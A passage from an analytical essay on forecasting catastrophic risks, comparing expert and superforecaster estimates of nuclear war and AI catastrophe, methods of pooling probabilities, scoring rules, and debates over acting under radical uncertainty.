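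The answer sheet may explain some of this, because anyone who left all the optional jumps blank implied, perhaps unintentionally, that escalation could not skip a level. But among people who filled in at least one jump, those who filled in more were no less confident about their favourite route. Some participants also struggled with conditional probability, which was new to them. Acton and his colleagues conclude that the uncertainty comes from escalation itself and that forecasting only reveals it. That seems right about the disagreement over routes, which people also expressed in words, but the method probably produced some of the spread of twenty orders of magnitude.

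### What the estimates had in common

The workshops' results agreed much more closely on which steps matter most. For each step, the study calculated how far the chance of all-out war would fall if the chance of that step fell by 1 percent. This depends on the share of the total probability that comes from routes including that step. If 90 percent of a participant's probability of all-out war comes from routes on which the United States uses a nuclear weapon and the adversary then attacks an American state, making that last step 1 percent less likely cuts the total by 0.9 percent. The reduction is 0.9 percent whether she puts the total at 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, so people can agree on the ranking while disagreeing enormously about the risk.

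In all three workshops, the late steps tended to rank highest: from American nuclear use to an attack on an American state, from the adversary's first use to American use, and from a nuclear alert to first use. This is partly because the study measured the chance of an attack on an American state. If it had measured the chance of any nuclear use, the top two steps would have scored zero, because both come after a nuclear weapon has exploded. That choice of measure did not guarantee the ranking, since a few participants put most of the danger in jumps from a low level straight to level 5. But South Korea, which could suffer a nuclear attack at level 3, has little reason to adopt a ranking based on attacks on American states.

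The ranking also leaves out how hard each step is to prevent. The organisers told participants which step mattered most according to the participants' own figures, then asked for one practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled to think of any. Most recommended measures, such as hotlines, that they would probably have suggested before the workshop.

The participants' estimates also implied a probability of 0.4 to 0.45 that, if the adversary alerted its nuclear forces, it would do so before another hundred people had died. The organisers see early alerts as a promising target because historians can study past alerts. The agreement between workshops is less impressive than it looks, because averages of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by orders of magnitude, and in discussion people disagreed about whether the alert or the deaths would come first. Still, a government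 doesn't need an exact figure to conclude that it should prepare for an alert in the first days of a crisis.

In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war would be most likely to end after the adversary's first use, less likely to end after American use, and least likely to reach an American state. This optimism also depends on how the study defined use, which included any nuclear explosion outside the adversary's own territory, even a test at sea. Participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely form of first use, and that the United States was unlikely to respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Fewer participants might have been optimistic if only attacks had counted.

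Podvig and Nelson could fairly say that the workshops did not produce a probability of nuclear war that a president should rely on. But without the numbers, nobody would have noticed that people who all called escalation unpredictable had definite and incompatible expectations about it.

### Earlier nuclear estimates

Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, suggests that the most compelling estimates come from people who have managed a nuclear crisis, and even they disagree. Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, at least thirty times Bundy's one in 100. Bundy was writing twenty-six years after the crisis, but hindsight can't justify much of the gap, because a peaceful ending was at most twice as likely on his figure as on Kennedy's. Scouras thinks that what historians have since learned could support either man, depending on how dangerous one judges incidents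 like the one on the Soviet submarine.

In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked experts for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 29 percent and a standard deviation of about 26 points. Lugar's report highlighted the mean and left out the standard deviation, and advocates have since used the survey to argue for important decisions. Scouras notes an odd cluster of answers at 50 to 59 percent. Some of the experts who gave those answers may have meant that they didn't know.

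Scouras concludes that most of the experts must have been wrong, since the true probability can lie in only one ten-point band. Someone who agrees with de Finetti that there is no true probability would reject this argument, but would still have to explain why people in the same profession held such different beliefs. The ten years passed without an attack, which rules out only an answer of 100 percent and favours an expert who said 5 percent over one who said 50 percent by less than two to one.

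The eight London forecasts of March 2022 show that people with good forecasting records can also differ hugely. Carnegie puts their range at seven orders of magnitude, although the highest and lowest figures on Samotsvety's own page differ by a factor of about a million, or six orders of magnitude. The expected loss of life ranged from under a minute to about two days. Yet anyone who thought leaving London for the month was as bad as losing a week of life should have stayed, whichever forecast she believed. The disagreement would have mattered much more if the highest forecast had been a hundred times higher.

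### Experts and superforecasters

For the largest survey of nuclear experts, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked about a single outcome instead of a chain of steps. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent, or roughly 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. Half of the experts' answers fell between 1 and 18.5 percent. That range is wide, but much narrower than Carnegie's, even allowing for the extremes it leaves out.

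The experts and superforecasters did not differ significantly in their views on deterrence, on whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, on disarmament or on the dangers of nuclear energy. So differences in these views probably don't explain the gap between their medians, although 41 superforecasters are too few to rule it out. A third of the participants gave at least one set of estimates that contradicted itself or their written reasons. For example, a participant might say that catastrophe would become less likely whether or not some event happened. Williams and colleagues dropped the contradictory answers, which made up less than 5 percent of the total.

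As at Carnegie's workshops, people agreed more closely about relative effects than absolute ones. The median expert thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would cut the risk by 50 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 42 percent. In absolute terms, though, the experts' figures imply a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, about six times the superforecasters' 0.4.

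The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had already shown a wider gap on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the medians for extinction from any cause were 6 percent among experts in the various risks and 1 percent among superforecasters. The participants had months to argue and incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

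The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the superforecasters were slightly more worried about this than the experts.

| Event | Year of survey | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
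|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2022 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2022 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10% by 2100 | 2022 | 8% | 4% |
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 2026 | 62% | 70% |

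On AI, superforecasters therefore disagree with the experts mainly over whether a disaster would grow until it killed a large share of humanity. For the last event in the table, both groups can draw on industrial accidents and cyberattacks, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about past cases. The comparison is rough because only 12 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts answered the 2022 questions.

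### What the newer AI surveys measure

Individual estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe cover nearly the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who also said that anybody giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent on a similar question, which the audience at a Harvard event answered before it began. The audience had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had advanced considerably.

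The estimates also depend on how a survey defines catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The standing panel's median expert gave at most a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the panel defined catastrophe as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the three-round survey counted a million deaths, losses of $100 billion, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation, so some outcomes could qualify without killing anyone.

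It's also hard to tell the overall chance of catastrophe from 18 such probabilities. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, told the University of Queensland (2026) that the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one would be 10 percent if all the risks struck together or not at all, but 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent.

Experts' numbers also differ because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. The standing panel's median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Two people could accept both estimates and still give very different overall probabilities because they disagree about the speed. The panel's two figures can't be combined using its own view of how likely rapid progress is, because it did not give one. In an earlier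 survey the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute first reported this as a probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after titotal and another reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ because an expert who was 90 percent sure that progress would be slow might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

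### How to average people who disagree

A government that wants one number has to combine the estimates, and the choice of method can matter as much as the choice of experts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. Williams and colleagues used the median partly because a few extreme answers can't change it much, but that is a disadvantage if the people who gave those answers know something the others don't.

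Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 0.38 percent a year for a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, which Samotsvety and Scoblic both used, is a mean. In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, she combined 0.9 percent from Barrett and colleagues' work on false alarms, 0.24 percent from a 2015 survey of national security experts, and 0.01 percent from superforecasters in 2018. Samotsvety considered her method of averaging suboptimal. Its own forecasts used the geometric mean of odds, which turns each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

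pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Applying this to Rodriguez's three figures gives 0.13 percent a year, about a third of her result. Low estimates affect the geometric mean much more than the ordinary mean. If the superforecasters had said 0.001 percent instead of 0.01, the ordinary mean would still be 0.38 percent, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.06. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were. The two methods also give different results for the London forecasts. With all eight included, the geometric mean of odds was 3.1 micromorts, while the ordinary mean must have been at least 14, because the highest forecast alone contributes that much.

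*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on an online forum, considers two experts who give 10 percent and 1 percent. The ordinary mean is 5.5 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2 percent. If one expert is right and we have no idea which, 5.5 percent is correct, for the same reason that the mean was correct for Narayanan and Kapoor's uncertain forecaster. The geometric method makes more sense if each expert has part of the evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, proved that under certain assumptions the geometric method gives the same answer as a Bayesian who treats other people's opinions as evidence. Under standard assumptions, averaging the probabilities can't do this except in trivial cases.

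Neither method can correct for poor inputs. Barrett and colleagues' 0.9 percent covers only wars that start by mistake, so anyone who believes it must put the total risk at 0.9 percent or more. The superforecasters' 0.01 percent covers only about two and a half years, ending in 2020. Rodriguez warns readers not to put too much weight on the result and calls it "deceptively precise". There is good reason to agree, because the result could be 0.13 or 0.38 percent depending on a choice that most readers never see.

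### Ignorance or error

Experts can disagree widely even if one of them knows the answer. If ten people estimate the height of a mountain and only one has surveyed it, her figure is no less reliable because the other nine differ. But an outsider needs some way to recognise the surveyor. At Carnegie's workshops, professional background didn't help, because specialists' and forecasters' estimates were spread over the same enormous range. A president listening to them would be little better off if one of them was right than if none was.

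Experts can also disagree while being unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and differences between experts for the other half. Many of these experts therefore gave ranges wide enough to include some of their colleagues' answers. A single p(doom) omits this range, so two people who say 2 and 20 percent may sound further apart than they are.

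*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent. Neither forecast was absurd, but the outcome will give us some reason to trust one group more than the other. We can't use outcomes this way to settle an argument about human extinction.

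An outsider can still form an estimate when people disagree about very small probabilities. Suppose fourteen people assess a crisis with China, one says 9 percent, and the rest say practically zero. If she thinks each is equally likely to be right, her own estimate should be about 0.6 percent, whether the others said one in a million or 1 in 10²¹. To get below one in a million, she would have to give the person who said 9 percent less than a 1 in 90,000 chance of being right. She would need evidence about who forecasts well to justify that much confidence.

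## Whether a good forecasting record supports a forecast of catastrophe

The usual evidence that someone forecasts well is her scores on questions whose answers are now known. Forecasters mostly use two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (f − x)²

The logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happened and −ln(1 − f) if it didn't, with the sign reversed so that a lower score is better under both rules.

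| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.82 | 0.000001 |

Suppose forecasters are asked whether a ceasefire will last until the end of the year. If it does, someone who said 90 percent gets a better score than someone who said 60 percent, though she may only have been lucky. Over many questions, however, exaggeration worsens her average score. If the true chance is 70 percent each time, a forecast of 70 percent gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while a forecast of 90 percent gets 0.25 (lower is better). Honest forecasts also get the best average score under the logarithmic rule, but its penalty for extreme confidence in a wrong forecast is much heavier.

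The last two rows matter most for catastrophes. As long as nothing happens, forecasts of 1 percent and one in a million get almost the same score. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be alive afterward to compute the other columns.

### What Tetlock's tournaments showed

Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly those experts did. The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and simple extrapolation from base rates, but the study did not show that they were no better than random guessing.

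The better-known results come from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes how the winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". About 70 percent of them kept that status the following year, compared with the 2 percent or so expected from luck alone. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. By Tetlock's account, the project also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30 percent.

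So forecasting skill exists and lasts. But the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, such as whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. A person could therefore become a superforecaster without showing that she could tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

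Tetlock and colleagues have since scored some much longer-range forecasts, which 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Participants estimated the chance that various states would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. When the specialists gave a state more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, while the others were wrong 45 percent of the time. On whether borders would change or regions secede, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were tiny, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Still, the results count against the view that nobody can foresee anything in world politics 25 years ahead. They also show that expertise can help with forecasts on one subject but not on a related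 one.

### A hundred million questions

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100 percent. F always gives the exact probability. G does the same but, out of caution, never goes below 1 percent. They find that it would take about a hundred million questions to have a 95 percent chance of F scoring better than G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

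Both figures depend on F and G answering different questions. Their policies differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly there. Each one's total also depends heavily on luck, because some questions have more surprising outcomes than others, and it takes an enormous number of questions for that luck to average out.

But everyone in a forecasting tournament can answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on 99 percent of them, whatever happened, so luck on those questions wouldn't affect the difference between their total scores. The calculation below for this case is not from Narayanan and Kapoor.

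Call G's floor ε, here 0.01, and take a question whose true probability p is below it. If the event doesn't happen, F's logarithmic score is better by about ε − p. If it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p). F's average advantage is therefore about

(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)

If p ranges evenly from 0 to ε, this averages ε/4. The variance of the advantage comes almost entirely from the few events that happen. It is about p (ln(ε/p))², which also averages ε/4. After n such questions, F's expected lead is nε/4, with a standard deviation of √(nε/4). On a bell curve, F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

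nε/4 = 1.645 × √(nε/4), so n = 4 × 1.645²/ε ≈ 10.8/ε

With a floor of 1 percent, that comes to about 1,100 questions if every one has a true probability below 1 percent. In Narayanan and Kapoor's mixture, only a fraction ε of the questions are that improbable, so the total is 10.8/ε², or about 110,000. The same steps for the Brier score give about 8.1/ε², or 81,000 instead of a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out constants. With these restored, their version needs about two billion questions by the logarithmic rule, roughly 20,000 times as many as the 110,000 above. These figures are approximate because only five or six of the 1,100 improbable events would happen, too few for a bell curve to fit well. An exact calculation would require somewhat more questions.

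A test with 1,100 questions is large but possible. An organiser could ask for the chance that each of 1,100 named ships will sink this year. Fewer questions would be enough to reveal a larger error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If she were right, three of the events would happen on average, and there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did.

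Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds after this correction. If G's floor were one in a million instead of 1 percent, the test would need about 11 million questions, all about events less likely than that. Nobody could write that many questions or know in advance that the events were so unlikely. Existing records are also less informative than they could be. Tetlock's long-range forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. To compute logarithmic scores, Tetlock and colleagues changed each zero to 1 percent, which gave every forecaster the same floor as G.

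The larger difficulty is that G overestimates every rare event in the same way, whereas a real forecaster might be excellent on ships and wrong only about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine somebody with a fine record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't persuade us, but the example is not decisive, because we already have strong reasons to think aliens won't land, and no record on elections could outweigh them. Kokotajlo points out that people who were accurate on some geopolitical questions tended to be accurate on others, even though the questions were quite varied. He takes that as a sign of general skill, but accepts that the data don't directly show how predictable advanced AI is.

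Reciprocal scoring, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used in 2022, scores forecasts without waiting for the outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. In some real settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid policies, it produced answers as good as those from ordinary scoring. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that it worked where more effort could bring people closer to the truth. If everyone in the group shares the same mistaken hunch about extinction, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for repeating it.

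### What became of the tournament's forecasts

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the Persuasion Tournament's 172 questions had answers, so it was possible to check whether people with better short-term records gave higher or lower estimates of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that they did neither, as the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

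That is only weak evidence that no link exists, because thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill too roughly to reveal a modest correlation, and many of them had nothing to do with AI. Still, trusting the more accurate forecasters did not help settle the argument over extinction.

The check also undermines advice from Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote in 2024 that if we give the tournament's estimates any weight, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because specialists tend to forecast less well. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields turned out to be almost equally accurate.

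On AI, the experts did better.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

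Multiplying each column suggests that these results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence if the four results were independent, but they all depended on how quickly language models improved. Each result alone favours the experts by a factor of two to four, and the combined evidence may not be much stronger than that.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture, so we shouldn't conclude that experts are better forecasters in general. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

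Individual forecasters, whether experts or superforecasters, failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change, which is the most awkward finding for anyone who relies on track records. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The same rule gives every catastrophe a probability of zero. It will keep scoring well on such questions until the first catastrophe, and we can't use its record up to then to predict when that will be.

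### Being right about progress

Most forecasts made since 2022 have underestimated AI progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared eighteen months of predictions with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. What company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

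Todd had joined the standing panel of AI forecasters in August 2025 and included his own misses. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The largest errors concerned unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. That result favours, by a factor of 2.7, the panel members who had put the chance by 2040 at 81 percent over those who had put it at 30 percent.

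"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about the end of 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The clear miss was another underestimate. AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

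Todd judges *AI 2027* to be among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. It is also one of the most alarming. If it was right about progress when most superforecasters were wrong, that might seem a reason to trust it about the danger as well.

How far that follows depends on which part of the estimate the record tests. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes how a group of superforecasters assessed his argument. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds, at 40 percent by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI out of human control by 2200. Multiplying gives a 2.4 percent chance of a catastrophe that follows AGI by 2070. If the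 events of 2025 and 2026 convinced them that AGI by 2070 was certain, their estimate would rise to 6 percent, and further success in forecasting when AGI arrives could not raise it any higher. Superforecasters' mistakes about progress are therefore a good reason to think their original estimates of catastrophe were too low, even if their estimates of the risk once AGI arrives were right.

The second number, the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, is where the widest disagreements lie. These are the last three of Carlsmith's six steps:

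| Step, given the ones before | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

None of the questions that Todd reviewed tests any of these figures. Someone who correctly predicted that an AI would win a gold medal in mathematics was predicting what AI can do, and may have no special insight into whether people will keep control of it. Carlsmith did not move his own estimate far towards the superforecasters', and neither side's record required him to.

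The speed of AI progress can also affect the danger. The standing panel's median estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe were 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. Someone who accepted both estimates and learned in 2026 that progress was rapid should now say 10 percent. She has a good reason to raise her estimate, but the 10 percent is still a judgment that no outcome has tested.

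Todd's review offers slight evidence that people can forecast AI's consequences accurately even when they misjudge its capabilities. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, including people who had greatly underestimated how fast AI would advance. That doesn't show that they are also right about extinction.

A more deliberate attempt to find a short-term test had little success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics looked together for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer. They started about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe, and the best near-term question they found was expected to close the gap by about one point. The groups were closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the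 next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40. It seems that questions forecasters can score in the next few years won't settle most of the disagreement.

### Alerts, borders and nuclear war

Nuclear forecasters have more to practise on. Border clashes happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored, as do arms tests and changes in the alert level of nuclear forces, when outsiders can detect them. The early steps in the Carnegie workshops' crises are events of this kind. But the participants' estimates tended to depend most on the later steps, which begin with the first use of a nuclear weapon, and no crisis between nuclear-armed states has ever provided an outcome against which to score forecasts of those steps.

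Skill with the early steps would be worth having, because a government that can foresee clashes has more time to prevent them. It can't settle how likely a clash is to become a nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters expected more states to acquire nuclear weapons than the experts did, but expected less nuclear conflict. If more states do acquire them, the superforecasters will earn the better score on proliferation, and a reader who then raises her estimate of nuclear war will be moving away from the people who earned it. (Few nuclear experts answered these questions, so the difference may not be reliable.)

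The forecasts from 1997 suggest the same thing. Participants' estimates of proliferation had almost no correlation with their estimates of nuclear war. Those who believed that deterrence is fragile tended to give higher estimates of war, with correlations of between 0.55 and 0.77 depending on the period. By 2022 participants could learn whether they had been right about Pakistan or North Korea, but they had no comparable way to find out whether deterrence was fragile.

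Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts of nuclear war itself. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and an 11 percent chance within 25. The other participants said 13 and 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. People who thought deterrence was robust also scored better than those who thought it was fragile, but they had given lower probabilities, so any period without nuclear use would have favored them.

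The evidence for this ranking is very weak. Twenty-five years without nuclear use were only about 1.09 times as likely on the specialists' estimate as on the others'. If a state had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. As Tetlock and colleagues put it, we can't know whether the risk in those years was 5 percent a year and we were lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller.

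Someone might still trust the specialists for their record on proliferation and the consistency of their figures. At a constant rate, a risk of 11 percent over 25 years implies 37 percent over a century, close to the 40 percent they gave. The others' 18 percent implies 55 percent, but they gave 42 percent. So the specialists reasoned more consistently about how risk accumulates, which is a reason to take their estimates more seriously. But this makes almost no difference to the forecast for 2097, because the two groups' answers are only two points apart.

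## What to do without an agreed number

Pelopidas and Egeland say that nobody can measure the risk of nuclear war, and they want disarmament. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of extinction by AI, and they don't want governments to restrict AI development. If not knowing the odds were enough to settle what to do, it should favour caution in both cases or in neither, so each pair must have added another premise.

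### What the premise leaves out

Suppose an official knows only that a disaster might happen this year and that some precaution would make it less likely. To decide whether to take the precaution, she needs some idea of how bad the disaster would be and what downsides the precaution would have. If she lacks evidence on those points too, she needs a rule about who has to prove their case.

The nuclear critics who favour restraint argue mostly from how bad the disaster would be. Tom Vaughan, for example, called any probability of general nuclear war too high. These critics also assume that restraint is less dangerous than keeping large arsenals, which Nye doubts, and they expect nuclear-armed states to justify themselves.

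Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would have large downsides and would probably make extinction more likely. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, partly because of what a government owes the people it restricts. They are also wary of arguments based on the size of the disaster. AI as Normal Technology describes people who give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent every life that might ever be lived. On that view, everybody's top priority should be to prevent extinction, however unlikely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the loss from not believing would be infinite.

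Infinite losses cause just as much trouble for someone who wants to disarm. If nuclear war is infinitely bad, keeping weapons has an infinite expected loss because it could lead to nuclear war. Giving them up has the same expected loss because a rival might then attack, so a state can't use expected loss to choose between them.

Either side in these disputes can place the burden of proof on the other without knowing any more about the odds. A defender of deterrence could say that the world has gone eighty years without a nuclear war, so anyone who wants to scrap the arsenals must first show that doing so is safe. Someone worried about AI could say that a company must show its systems are safe before selling them, as drug companies do. The critics also disagree about whether the burden falls on whoever wants change. Narayanan and Kapoor put it there, but the nuclear critics put it on governments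 that want to keep their arsenals.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a bolder conclusion from ignorance in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that the correct response to predictions of extinction by AI is "radical agnosticism", meaning that we should consider every specific scenario pretty unlikely. Nobody who saw the first printing presses foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion, and he thinks nobody can foresee the results of AI. He also suspects that people who argue about the subject at length talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to describe destruction than to see how a complicated society will hold together. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

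Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defines the fallacy as concluding that something will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would be no reason to stop worrying. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is killing us, and call the danger 1 percent, but could also get half a percent by making the list longer.

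Alexander thinks base rates are no better here. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate of zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has replaced its human-like predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time, which suggests a rate of 100 percent. He also rejects treating a danger as zero until someone proves it. He recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors found no study of whether the virus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, though there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

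A further problem with Cowen's agnosticism is that each specific scenario can be unlikely while the chance that one of them happens is substantial. If there were sixty ways for AI to kill everyone, no two of which could both happen, and each had a 0.5 percent chance, the total would be 30 percent.

However, not knowing the odds doesn't mean they are high. Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at 33 percent and says he reached that figure by thinking about the question a lot, but the starship example gives no reason to prefer it to 3 percent.

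The rest of Cowen's argument still stands, because it is about the downsides of caution. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He replies that Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with physical safety and no radical technological change, and that this period is ending whatever they do, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option. He adds that waiting might leave China to build the most advanced AI, and would delay AI's help with other dangers. Astral Codex Ten doesn't answer these points.

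Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. But he also holds that nobody can predict even the medium-term results of a radical technology, so he can't be very confident in either forecast. He also leaves out the options between halting AI and rushing ahead. Even if AI has to be developed sooner or later, developers can still wait for safety checks. Cowen partly accepts this, since he supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

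### Planning for what is possible

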